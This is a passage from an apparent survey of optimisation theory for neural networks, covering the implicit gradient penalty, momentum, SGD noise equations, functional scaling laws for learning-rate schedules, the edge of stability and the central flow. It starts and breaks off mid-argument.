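The penalty thus lowers the sharpness at which oscillation begins. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.04$, the threshold falls from 200 to 78, and the sharpness of the trained network levelled off at this lower value. An actual step size of 0.04 would have a threshold of 50. Any gain in test accuracy could therefore come from the lower sharpness rather than from the shallower path that the theory describes. Cohen and colleagues make this point about later experiments by others, but it also applies to the ResNet's 12% gain. They hypothesise that following the penalised flow accurately, with very small steps, would not improve generalisation.

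### Heavy ball with a fixed momentum coefficient

The correction may matter more with momentum. With a fixed coefficient $\beta$, the small-step limit of heavy ball is gradient flow at a higher speed, so it predicts that heavy ball and plain descent reach the same minimum. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*, found that the two methods converged to different minima from the same starting point in the two-weight model.

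To first order, and once the momentum has built up, the corrected equation is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac1{1-\beta}\,\nabla\Bigl(L+\frac\eta4\cdot\frac{1+\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\|\nabla L\|^2\Bigr).$$

At $\beta=0.9$, momentum makes the penalty 190 times as large as for plain descent with the same $\eta$. Plain descent with step size $10\eta$ moves at the same speed, but its penalty is only 10 times as large, so momentum is not equivalent to a larger step size.

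Ghosh and colleagues found this first correction in 2023, and Lyu and colleagues extend it to any power of $\eta$. They derive a recursion for the gap between the iterates and the equation's solution over the whole run, and choose each new term to cancel the next power of $\eta$ in that gap. Matching one step at a time isn't enough, because every update also depends on the one before. The coefficients change from update to update at first, since momentum starts at zero. After update $k$ the speed factor is $(1-\beta^{k+1})/(1-\beta)$, which at $\beta=0.9$ is within 1% of its final value after about 45 updates.

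In the two-weight model, the flow with two corrections was closest to heavy ball, the flow with one was next, and the sped-up gradient flow was furthest away. For a single mode with $\beta=0.9$ and $\eta s=0.001$, the exact decay per update is 0.01119. The sped-up flow gives 0.01000, one correction gives 0.01095, and two give 0.01113.

Momentum makes the correction much larger, but the series for a single mode of curvature $s$ then converges only if $\eta s<(1-\sqrt\beta)^2$. This bound is 0.0026 at $\beta=0.9$, compared with 1 for plain descent. Above this bound the mode oscillates, and one needs the second-order equation that keeps inertia.

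When $\beta$ is close to 1, the second correction is approximately the gradient of $g\cdot Hg$, so it penalises curvature along the direction of descent. Lyu and colleagues conclude that heavy ball should tend to follow paths with less of this curvature. They trained a network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta=0.1$, using the full data set for every update. The measured curvature settled near $2/\eta=20$ under plain descent, while under heavy ball with $\beta=0.9$ it was lower and kept falling. This agrees with their prediction, but at this step size the expansion holds only for curvatures below about 0.03, so the experiment is weak evidence that the correction is the cause.

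### Which solution a diagonal linear network reaches

A diagonal linear network is simple enough to show exactly how the step size changes the solution. Each layer multiplies each input by a separate weight, without mixing inputs. If $D$ layers share the weights $u_j$, the network predicts $\sum_j\theta_jx_j$ with coefficients $\theta_j=u_j^D$. These coefficients stay positive if they start positive, so the full model subtracts a second product of the same form to allow negative ones. Suppose there are fewer examples than inputs, so infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly.

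Take $D=2$ and the loss $L(\theta)=\frac1{2n}\|X\theta-y\|^2$. Gradient flow on the weights gives

$$\frac{d\ln\theta_j}{dt}=-4\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

The gradient $X^\top(X\theta-y)/n$ is always a combination of the rows of $X$, so the total change in $\ln\theta$ is one too. This is the condition for the final $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_j\theta_j\Bigl(\ln\frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j(0)}-1\Bigr)$$

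among all exact fits with non-negative coefficients. If every coefficient starts at the same tiny value $\varepsilon$, the largest term is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)\sum_j\theta_j$. The flow then ends close to the fit with the smallest sum of coefficients, and such fits are usually sparse, with most coefficients at zero. For example, suppose that the data require only $2\theta_1+\theta_2=2$. The fit with the smallest sum is $(1,0)$. The flow ends at $(0.951,0.098)$ from $\varepsilon=0.01$ and at $(0.9995,0.001)$ from $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

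A discrete update multiplies $u_j$ by $1-2\eta\,\partial L/\partial\theta_j$, so $\ln\theta_j$ changes by

$$2\ln\Bigl(1-2\eta\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\Bigr)\approx-4\eta\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}-4\eta^2\Bigl(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\Bigr)^2.$$

Summed over training, the first term is again a combination of the rows of $X$. The squares generally are not, but we can absorb them into the starting point. Descent ends where the flow would have ended if it had started from

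$$\ln\tilde\theta_j(0)\approx\ln\theta_j(0)-4\eta^2\sum_k\Bigl(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}(k)\Bigr)^2.$$

The number of updates grows as $1/\eta$, so the shift is proportional to $\eta$. Because the shift depends on every gradient along the path, one can calculate it after a run but not predict it beforehand.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove the exact version for any number of layers and show that the iterates converge. An earlier analysis transferred the result from gradient flow using standard bounds for Euler's method, and needed exponentially small steps. The new proof analyses gradient descent directly, as a method with a small perturbation, and allows much larger steps.

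The changed starting point doesn't directly make the solution sparser. It is lowest for the coefficients whose gradients were largest, which tend to be the ones the solution needs, and the minimisation penalises a coefficient more when it starts lower. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, descent with $\eta=0.05$ ends at $(0.943,0.114)$, slightly less sparse than the flow's solution. Lyu and colleagues do expect a sparser result for heavy ball in two-layer diagonal networks when the initial weights are large compared with the solution, because the first correction then acts mainly as a smaller initialisation.

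In either case the initial scale matters far more than the step size. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut recovered a vector with 3 nonzero entries out of 100 from 20 measurements, starting from coefficients of $10^{-5}$. The shift grew linearly with $\eta$, as predicted. But when they calculated their bound on the distance from the sparsest type of solution, the step size had an almost negligible effect compared with the initial scale.

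The same argument covers training on random subsets of the examples (minibatches). A minibatch gradient is still a combination of rows of $X$, so the only change is that the squared terms now contain the minibatch gradients. The theorem assumes that some solution fits all the examples exactly, so every minibatch gradient vanishes at that solution, and the sum of squares stays finite.

### Drift along the minima when labels are noisy

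If the labels contain noise that the model can't fit, minibatch gradients never vanish, and the correction keeps acting after the average loss has reached its minimum. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, study this case with a modified loss that averages the penalty over minibatches $b$ of $B$ examples:

$$L+\frac\eta4\,\mathbb E\|\nabla L_b\|^2=L+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\eta}{4B}\,V,$$

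where $L_b$ is the loss on one minibatch and $V$ is the variance of the gradient from a single example. At a minimum only the last term remains.

The network has two linear layers, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and is trained to reproduce its input, with noise added to the labels. Every pair with $A_2A_1=I$ is optimal. When the input is one-dimensional, $V$ is proportional to $a_1^2+1/a_1^2$ on the curve $a_1a_2=1$, so it is smallest at $a_1=a_2=\pm1$. Stochastic gradient descent moved quickly to the curve and then drifted slowly along it to one of these two points. Gradient flow on the average loss would have stopped where it first reached the curve.

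With many inputs, the penalty predicts that the singular values of the first layer are the fourth roots of the noise variances, so a direction with sixteen times the noise variance should have twice the singular value. Trained networks closely matched this prediction, although Arditi and colleagues do not prove that training converges to the minimisers of the penalty. This match is better evidence than a correlation between step size and test accuracy, since the average loss does not favour any of these solutions.

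## Stochastic gradient descent and learning-rate schedules

Minibatch noise moves the parameters slowly along the minima. It also makes them fluctuate, which stops the loss from falling all the way to its minimum. Practitioners therefore lower the step size during training, following a learning-rate schedule. Gradient flow can't explain why this works, because its solution depends only on the elapsed time.

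Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a random batch of $B$ examples instead of the whole data set. The result is right on average but has a random error $\xi(k)$:

$$w(k+1)=w(k)-\eta\,\bigl(\nabla L(w(k))+\xi(k)\bigr).$$

The error has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma(w)/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single example.

### Keeping the noise in the equation

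To reach flow time $t$, stochastic gradient descent makes $t/\eta$ updates, each of which adds a random displacement with variance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$. The variances of independent displacements add up to about $\eta t\,\Sigma/B$, which goes to zero with $\eta$. The errors of successive batches therefore average out as $\eta \to 0$, and the limit is gradient flow.

A stochastic differential equation keeps the noise by leaving $\eta$ in the equation:

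$$dw=-\nabla L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{\eta}\,\Bigl(\frac{\Sigma(w)}{B}\Bigr)^{1/2}dZ_t.$$

Here $Z_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any interval of length $h$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $h$, and independent of its changes over non-overlapping intervals. An Euler step of length $\eta$ for this equation has the same mean and covariance as one update of the algorithm.

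Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved that the equation approximates the algorithm in the weak sense. This means that, up to a fixed flow time, the average of any smooth function of the parameters over many training runs differs from its average over many solutions of the equation by at most a constant times $\eta$. A single run need not match a single solution, because the Brownian path is unrelated to the examples drawn in that run.

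This guarantee alone is a weak reason to prefer the equation to gradient flow. The noise changes such averages only by an amount of order $\eta$, so gradient flow satisfies a bound of the same order. The noise term is useful because it describes effects that gradient flow leaves out.

### The noise floor

Take the parabola $L=\frac12sw^2$ and suppose that the gradient noise has constant variance $\nu$. Let $m(k)$ be the average of $w(k)^2$ over runs. Squaring the update and averaging gives

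$$m(k+1)=(1-\eta s)^2\,m(k)+\eta^2\nu.$$

The first term shrinks what is left of the starting error, while the second adds new noise. They balance when the average loss is

$$\frac{\eta\nu}{2(2-\eta s)}\approx\frac{\eta\nu}{4}.$$

The stochastic differential equation gives exactly $\eta\nu/4$. The loss therefore settles at a level proportional to the step size, and lowering $\eta$ reduces that level but also slows the descent towards it. The table shows the average loss after 100 updates with $s=\nu=1$, starting from $w=1$, where the loss is 0.5.

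| Step size | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.0263 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.0692 |
| 0.1 for 50 updates, then 0.01 | 0.0112 |
| $1/(k+2)$ at update $k$ | 0.0050 |

With a step size of 0.1, training reaches its floor early. With 0.01, the floor is much lower, but training is still far from it. Starting with a large step size and ending with a small one works better than either, and the last schedule is the best possible for this problem.

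The equation is accurate here as long as $\eta s$ is small. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) iterates the same recursion for a quadratic model with many coordinates, and the final losses from the recursion, the equation and simulated training were almost identical. The equation predicts a finite floor at every step size, but the true floor is 5% higher than predicted at $\eta s=0.1$, twice as high at $\eta s=1$, and infinite at $\eta s=2$, where the algorithm becomes unstable.

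*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) traces the error to a missing term. The algorithm's mean squared step is $\eta^2$ times the sum of the noise variance and the squared average gradient, but the noise in the equation includes only the variance. In the one-mode example, adding the squared gradient gives exactly the right loss floor and stability limit, although the loss then approaches the floor slightly too slowly.

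### A formula for the whole loss curve

The schedule $1/(k+2)$ works badly when there are weak modes, because its flow time grows only as $\log k$. After a million updates, 87% of a mode with $s=0.01$ remains unlearned. A good schedule has to accumulate enough flow time to learn the weak modes and still end with little noise.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the loss at every point in training under an arbitrary learning-rate schedule. Scaling laws usually relate the final loss to the amount of data and the size of the model. This one is called "functional" because it takes the whole schedule as input.

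The model is linear in a fixed set of features, and training makes a single pass, so every batch contains new examples. There are three main assumptions. First, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance fall as $s_j=j^{-q}$ with $q>1$. Second, mode $j$ contributes about $j^{-1-aq}$ to the initial error, so a larger $a$ puts more of the target's signal in the strong modes and makes the target easier to learn. Third, the features have no heavy tails, which makes the gradient noise in each mode proportional to its eigenvalue times the current loss.

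Li, Chen and colleagues then change the clock. They measure progress by the accumulated learning rate,

$$t_k=\sum_{i<k}\eta_i,$$

which they call intrinsic time, instead of the number of updates. On this clock the gradient part of the stochastic equation is the same for every schedule. The schedule affects only the noise, through the ratio $\eta/B$.

In each mode, the initial squared error decays as $e^{-2s_jt}$, and noise that enters at time $z$ has decayed by $e^{-2s_j(t-z)}$ at time $t$. Although every mode decays exponentially, their sum follows a power law. By time $t$, training has learned roughly the modes with $s_j>1/t$, which are the first $t^{1/q}$. The remaining modes hold a total error of about $t^{-a}$. A similar sum for the noise gives a decay of $t^{-(2-1/q)}$. For a model that includes only the first $M$ modes, the excess test error is then, up to constant factors,

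$$M^{-aq}+(1+t)^{-a}+\int_0^tK(t-z)\,\bigl[(1+z)^{-a}+\sigma^2\bigr]\,\frac{\eta(z)}{B}\,dz,\qquad K(t)=(1+t)^{-(2-1/q)}.$$

The term $M^{-aq}$ is the error from modes the model lacks, which training cannot remove. The second term is the signal not yet learned, which is what gradient flow would leave at time $t$. The integral adds up the noise from all earlier moments. Its bracket contains the two sources of noise: the error remaining at time $z$, which makes gradients differ between batches even when the labels are exact, and the label noise $\sigma^2$. The forgetting kernel $K$ gives the weight that old noise still has. With $q=4$, noise has lost 98% of its weight after nine units of intrinsic time.

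The noise at time $z$ depends on the loss at time $z$, so the loss appears on both sides of the equation. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the loss in the noise term with the unlearned signal changes only the constants, if $\eta/B$ stays small enough. The formula then holds at all times for hard targets, with $a\le1-1/q$. For easier targets, it holds until a time of order $M^q$, when the model has learned all its modes.

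### Which schedule is best?

With a constant step size, the integral levels off at about $\eta\sigma^2/B$, which is again the noise floor. The excess error then has the same form as in large-batch training without momentum, plus the term $M^{-aq}$. To compare schedules, we take $M$ to be unlimited and tune the peak step size for a data set of $D$ examples. The table is for a hard target, with $a=0.5$ and $q=4$, and omits constant factors.

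| Schedule | Excess error | With a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $D^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 |
| Exponential decay | $(D/\log D)^{-1/2}$ | 0.0037 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | $D^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |

A warmup-stable-decay schedule quickly raises the step size to its peak, holds it there for most of training, and lowers it only near the end. Developers of large language models use it widely, including for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. In the formula, it does better than exponential decay because the step size stays large for longer, so more intrinsic time accumulates. Exponential decay over the whole run reduces intrinsic time by a factor of about $\log k$.

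Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, solved for the best schedule. Fix the number of updates $N$ and the total intrinsic time $T$, and let $\eta(\tau)$ be the step size when the clock reads $\tau$. The clock takes $d\tau/\eta(\tau)$ updates to advance by $d\tau$, so the problem is to minimise

$$\int_0^TK(T-\tau)\,\eta(\tau)\,d\tau\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int_0^T\frac{d\tau}{\eta(\tau)}=N.$$

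By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two integrals is at least $\bigl(\int\sqrt K\bigr)^2$, with equality when $\eta(\tau)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K(T-\tau)}$. In terms of updates, this step size falls approximately as

$$\Bigl(1-\frac kN\Bigr)^{2q-1}.$$

The noise left at the end is then about $T^{1/q}/N$, and balancing it against the unlearned signal $T^{-a}$ gives the best $T$. For easy targets, with $a>1-1/q$, the required peak step size is small, and the schedule should decay from the start. For hard targets, the required peak would make training unstable, so the best schedule stays at the largest stable step size and decays only at the end. This is the warmup-stable-decay schedule without the warmup. With $a=0.5$ and $q=4$, the decay takes about 27% of a run of 10,000 updates and 14% of a run of a million, again ignoring constants.

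The exact shape matters less than this suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues show that any decay that ends like $(1-k/N)^p$ with $p>q-1$ reaches the best rate once the peak learning rate is tuned. Cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave, ends with $p=2$, so it reaches the best rate when $q<3$. In simulations with $a=0.8$ and $q=5$, cosine decay followed the predicted slower rate of $N^{-0.71}$, while a decay with $p=4.2$ followed the optimal $N^{-0.80}$. A non-increasing schedule whose shape depends only on the update number $k$, such as $1/(k+2)$, can't reach the best rate even if the user rescales it for each $N$.

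Results for discrete one-pass training, as well as the stochastic equation, support these conclusions. Li, Wang and colleagues proved that, in the discrete setting, power decay reaches the best rate possible for any method on easy targets and the best rate possible for one-pass stochastic descent on hard ones.

Raising the batch size also reduces the injected noise, without shortening the continuous time each update covers, but each update uses more examples. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) uses the functional law to study this alternative.

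### Tests on simulations and language models

Li, Chen and colleagues compared the formula with discrete training at $a=0.5$ and $q=4$ under cosine, warmup-stable-decay and cyclic schedules, the last of which repeatedly raises and lowers the step size. The predicted curves closely matched the mean of 1,000 runs for all three. Under warmup-stable-decay, the loss fell more slowly than under cosine during the stable phase, but it dropped sharply once the decay began and finished lower. In a second experiment, mean final losses over 200 runs followed the predicted scaling, and the constant, exponential and warmup-stable-decay schedules ranked in the predicted order.

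The agreement between the loss curves is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the theory does not determine the constants and the comparison fits three of them to the simulated curves. A stricter test is to fit the constants on some schedules and predict the loss on another. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) does this for an extension of the law to SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. It fits six constants on cosine and warmup-stable-decay runs, then uses the same values to predict the loss on the cyclic schedule.

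Li, Chen and colleagues trained language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens (pieces of text). They fitted the law to runs whose step size fell by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ after 80% of training and again after 90%. The fitted law then predicted the loss curves well under two other schedules, cosine and warmup-stable-decay.

Next they searched numerically for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. It had a long stable phase, then decayed to far below the usual tenth of the peak learning rate. A 1-billion-parameter model reached a lower final loss with this schedule than with the three standard ones. For a 400-million-parameter model the advantage was about 0.01. Lowering the end point of an ordinary warmup-stable-decay schedule to nearly zero made little difference in a 100-million-parameter model, so the low final learning rate alone doesn't explain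 the gain.

These results support using the law for forecasting but provide little evidence about whether the kernel theory explains language models. The version used there has seven fitted constants, including the exponents for learning and forgetting, which the theory would derive from the spectrum and the target.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the qualitative claim about difficulty on small neural networks. In a regression problem, a two-layer network did best on a smooth target when the step size decayed from the start of training, and on a rougher target when it decayed over the second half. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, did best when the decay took up 40% of the period after warmup. When the network only had to distinguish animals from everything else, decay over the whole period was best. The image results are only suggestive because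 they are averages of three runs of five passes each.

### Noise while a deep linear network learns

In kernel regression the noise in a mode follows the overall loss. In a deep linear network it also depends on how much of that mode the network has learned. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added noise to the step-shaped dynamics of Saxe and colleagues. They kept the assumptions of whitened inputs and of balanced, aligned weights. Let $s$ now be the target strength of a mode and $u$ its learned strength. In a network with $D$ layers, the variance of the noise in $u$ per unit of time is

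$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,D^2\,\bigl[2(s-u)^2+\sigma^2\bigr]\,u^{4(D-1)/D}.$$

The power of $u$ makes the SGD noise small on the plateau, when the weights are small. The factor $(s-u)^2$ makes it small again once the network has learned the mode, if the labels are exact. The noise peaks in between, at $u=s/2$ with two layers and at $u=0.6s$ with four. Label noise moves the peak later. In a two-layer network, the peak disappears if the standard deviation of the label noise exceeds $s/2$, and the SGD noise then keeps growing as the network learns the mode.

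In experiments with small random weights, the measured noise peaked before each mode was fully learned, as predicted, even though the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. The peak grew in proportion to $\eta$ and to $1/B$. Noise did not change the order in which the network learned the modes, but stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn them all, compared with about 30 in a simulation of the equation.

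The final spread of $u$ also depends on the labels. With exact labels the noise vanishes at $u=s$, so the theory predicts that every run ends at exactly that value. With label noise, $u$ keeps fluctuating with a variance of about

$$\frac{\eta D}{2B}\,\sigma^2s^{2(D-1)/D}.$$

For two layers, $s=1$, $\sigma^2=0.1$, $\eta=0.005$ and a batch size of 1, this is a standard deviation of 0.022.

As predicted, the final values of stochastic gradient descent clustered tightly at $s$ with exact labels and spread out with noisy ones. The simulated equation unexpectedly showed some spread even with exact labels. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time step caused this, since the variance fell when they made the step finer, but they call this evidence weak. One reason to doubt their explanation is that, in the one-mode equation, each simulated step near $u=s$ multiplies the remaining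 distance by a random factor that is less than 1 on average, so the spread should disappear at any small time step.

### When the noise equation fails

Checking the equation on a real network is expensive, because a direct simulation needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at every small step. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way. Their algorithm divides the step size by a number $l$ and combines the gradients of two batches with the weights

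$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}2\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}2.$$

The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to $l$, so the noise variance grows $l$-fold. The noise per unit of time therefore stays the same as the steps shrink. At $l=1$ the method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and as $l$ grows it converges to the stochastic equation.

In experiments with a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the accuracy curves hardly changed up to $l=32$ at a batch size of 128 and $\eta=0.8$, so the equation described training well. At a batch size of 1,024 and $\eta=6.4$, the curves converged to a different curve from that of stochastic gradient descent. Yet the equation depends on the step size and batch size only through $\eta/B$, which is the same in both cases. This dependence is the basis of the linear scaling rule, by which practitioners multiply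 the step size by the same factor as the batch size. The rule also fails when batches are very large.

The cause is the squared gradient, which the equation omits. In the one-mode example, this omission makes the true floor exceed the equation's by a fraction equal to the average squared gradient divided by the noise variance. Li, Malladi and Arora proved a similar condition for networks with normalisation layers, which make the loss independent of the overall scale of the weights. If the average squared gradient exceeds the noise variance late in training, the equation's value for at least one of the squared size of the weights, the squared gradient and the noise is off by a factor of more than $\sqrt2$. Larger batches reduce the noise variance, so they make this failure more likely. Li, Malladi and Arora used a related condition to estimate, from a single small-batch run, the batch size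 up to which the scaling rule would hold.

The assumption that the noise is normally distributed seems to matter less. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, stochastic gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 89.4%, and full-batch descent with added normal noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%. Full-batch descent without noise reached 75.5% at the same step size.

Later work has found similar successes and failures. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) lists studies in which stochastic equations closely tracked various optimisers on convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, but warns that the equations can break down at large step sizes. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) replaces the stochastic equation with one for the mean and covariance of the parameters at a finite step size. In a deep linear network, this new equation predicted the learning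 curves far more accurately than gradient flow at large step sizes and small batches. It fails where the parameters are far from normally distributed.

With full batches the noise term is zero, and the stochastic equation becomes gradient flow, which has no stability limit. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under $(L_0,L_1)$-Smoothness* (2025) shows that the usual second-order correction also lacks one. The functional scaling law doesn't produce a stability limit either, so Li, Wang and colleagues had to impose one separately. For hard targets, this constraint sets the learning rate in the stable phase.

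## Neural-network training at step sizes where gradient flow fails

Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, and on a quadratic loss it diverges once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. A natural guess was therefore that training succeeds because the sharpness stays below this threshold.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors measured the sharpness of neural networks during full-batch training and found that it usually rises until it reaches $2/\eta$, then hovers around that value. The loss goes up and down over short stretches but falls in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

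### A run with a threshold of 200

In a typical run, Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and $\eta=0.01$, which puts the threshold at 200. Sharpness passed 200 near step 2,900. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, further each time, as they would on a quadratic. Soon the jumps were large enough to raise the loss.

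But the run didn't diverge. The sharpness dropped abruptly below 200 and the jumps shrank. Then the sharpness climbed again, and the cycle repeated. Near step 3,600 the second-largest eigenvalue also reached 200, and from then on the weights oscillated along two directions at once.

Gradient flow follows this run closely up to step 2,900, or flow time 29, though nobody has fully explained why it is so accurate until then. Afterwards the two paths move far apart. The flow's equation doesn't contain $\eta$, so nothing in it changes at a sharpness of 200.

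### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the sudden drop in 2023 by expanding the loss to third order, one order further than usual. Suppose that the weights are at $\bar w+xu$, where $\bar w$ is the centre of the oscillation, $u$ is the top eigenvector of the Hessian at $\bar w$ and $x$ is the current displacement. With $S$ for the sharpness, the gradient there is

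$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)=\nabla L(\bar w)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)+O(x^3).$$

The second term produces the oscillation, since a gradient step moves the weights by $-\eta Sx$ along $u$, which overshoots the centre if $\eta S>1$. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It is $\frac12x^2$ times the gradient of $u^\top Hu$, which equals $S$ because $u$ is the top eigenvector. (The eigenvector changes slightly as $\bar w$ moves, but this has no first-order effect, because $u$ already maximises $u^\top Hu$ among unit vectors.)

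The sign of $x$ changes at each update, so the second term nearly cancels over two updates. Because the third contains $x^2$, its sign stays the same. Every update therefore includes a step of size $\frac12\eta x^2$ down the gradient of the sharpness. This step is negligible when $x$ is small, but it quickly dominates once the oscillation has grown, which is why the sharpness drops so abruptly. Damian and his co-authors called the mechanism self-stabilisation.

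A loss with two parameters is enough to reproduce it:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,x^2-0.01\,y.$$

This is a valley whose floor is the line $x=0$, and $y$ is the curvature across it. The loss on the floor falls as $y$ increases, so descent moves towards steeper walls. One update multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta y$ and adds $\eta\,(0.01-\frac12x^2)$ to $y$. With $\eta=0.2$ the threshold is $y=10$. While $y$ is below the threshold, $x$ shrinks and $y$ rises by almost 0.002 per update. Once $y$ passes it, $x$ grows, and the curvature starts to fall when $x^2$ exceeds 0.02. The two effects balance at $y=10$ and $x=\pm0.141$, where $x$ flips sign at each update and $y$ does not change.

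### The central flow

Following the oscillation update by update is difficult in a real network. Even with one unstable direction the motion is sensitive to the starting point, and with several it is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore model only the average path. Over a few updates $x$ averages to zero and $x^2$ averages to some variance $\sigma^2$, so the averaged weights should follow

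$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla L(w)-\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w).$$

The remaining problem is to find $\sigma^2$. Write $r=-\nabla S\cdot\nabla L$ for the rate at which gradient flow alone would raise the sharpness, and $c=\|\nabla S\|^2$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\nabla S\cdot\frac{dw}{dt}=r-\tfrac12\,c\,\sigma^2.$$

In experiments the sharpness stops rising at $2/\eta$, so Cohen and colleagues impose $dS/dt=0$ there. Only one variance satisfies this, namely $\sigma^2=2r/c$. In the valley example $r=0.01$ and $c=1$, and the formula gives 0.02, the exact value. Substituting it into the equation for $w$ gives the central flow:

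$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\left(I-\frac{\nabla S\,\nabla S^\top}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\right)\nabla L(w).$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow projected onto the region $S\le2/\eta$. It follows ordinary gradient flow inside the region and moves along the boundary after reaching it. If $r$ becomes negative, gradient flow would lower the sharpness on its own, so $\sigma^2$ is set to zero and the path leaves the boundary.

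The derivation assumes the very fact it might have been expected to explain, that the sharpness stops at $2/\eta$. The gain is that everything else follows without any fitted constant. Along the central flow, for instance,

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{r^2}{c},$$

which is never positive, so the loss at the centre of the oscillation falls steadily even while the measured loss jumps about. It falls more slowly than under gradient flow from the same point, because the flow can't use the part of the gradient that raises sharpness. The measured loss is higher, since the weights bounce between the valley walls. Its average exceeds the loss at the centre by $\frac12S\sigma^2=\sigma^2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues compare the loss at the centre to what practitioners see after lowering the learning rate or averaging the weights.

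A larger step size $\eta$ makes each update cover more flow time but shrinks the region that training may enter. In full-batch experiments, the extra speed usually matters more, so larger steps reduce the loss faster as long as training doesn't diverge.

### Several unstable directions

With several eigenvalues at $2/\eta$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces the single variance, and the penalty becomes

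$$\tfrac12\nabla_w\langle H(w),\Sigma\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the derivative treats $\Sigma$ as fixed. Cohen and colleagues impose three conditions on $\Sigma$: no eigenvalue may rise above $2/\eta$, the oscillation must lie within the directions whose eigenvalue equals $2/\eta$, and $\Sigma$ must be a valid covariance, with no negative variances. Together these determine $\Sigma$ uniquely. Computing it means solving a semidefinite complementarity problem, and complementarity problems also arise in mechanics when one body presses against another and slides along it.

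In the vision-transformer run, the weights eventually oscillated along three directions at once. The motion along each looked erratic, but its smoothed variance closely matched the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, and the weights stayed close to the flow.

### How accurate it is

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, trained on CIFAR-10 images or a synthetic sorting task. The weights during training generally stayed close to the central flow, and were much closer to it than to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and, mostly, the network's outputs on individual examples. Matching individual outputs is a much harder test than matching a loss curve, because many different paths could produce the same curve.

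The flow matches real training less accurately as the step size grows, and at very large step sizes real training sometimes diverges midway, which never happens to the flow. The match is also worse when the loss isn't smooth. When Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation from GELU, a smooth function, to ReLU, which has a kink at zero, the accuracy declined. Large spikes during training can also separate the two paths. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gave worse results than squared error, for reasons they can't fully explain. Because the flow needs third derivatives and repeated eigenvector calculations, they could simulate it only for small networks and data sets.

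### RMSProp

Most large networks are trained with adaptive methods, which adjust the step sizes during training. RMSProp divides each component of the gradient by the square root of $\nu$, a running average of that component's square. RMSProp also reaches an edge of stability, but the threshold applies to the curvature after this rescaling.

Cohen and colleagues first analyse a simplified version with one $\nu$ for the whole network, so that the effective step size is $\eta/\sqrt\nu$. Oscillation now restores stability in two ways. It lowers the sharpness, as before, and it makes the gradients larger, which raises $\nu$ and shortens the steps. At the edge the two sides balance at

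$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt\nu}=\frac{2}{S(w)},$$

the largest stable step at the current weights. The method finds this value without ever computing the sharpness. The nominal learning rate $\eta$ has dropped out of the effective step size and affects only the strength of the sharpness penalty, which increases with $\eta$.

A higher learning rate therefore often slows training at first. Later it speeds training up, because the penalty has led the weights to flatter regions where longer steps are stable. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow but kept the step-size rule, the path entered sharper regions and training ended up slower.

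Full RMSProp has a separate $\nu$ for every parameter. Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix of inverse step sizes, $\sqrt{\nu_j}/\eta$. Once the running averages have settled, $P$ solves

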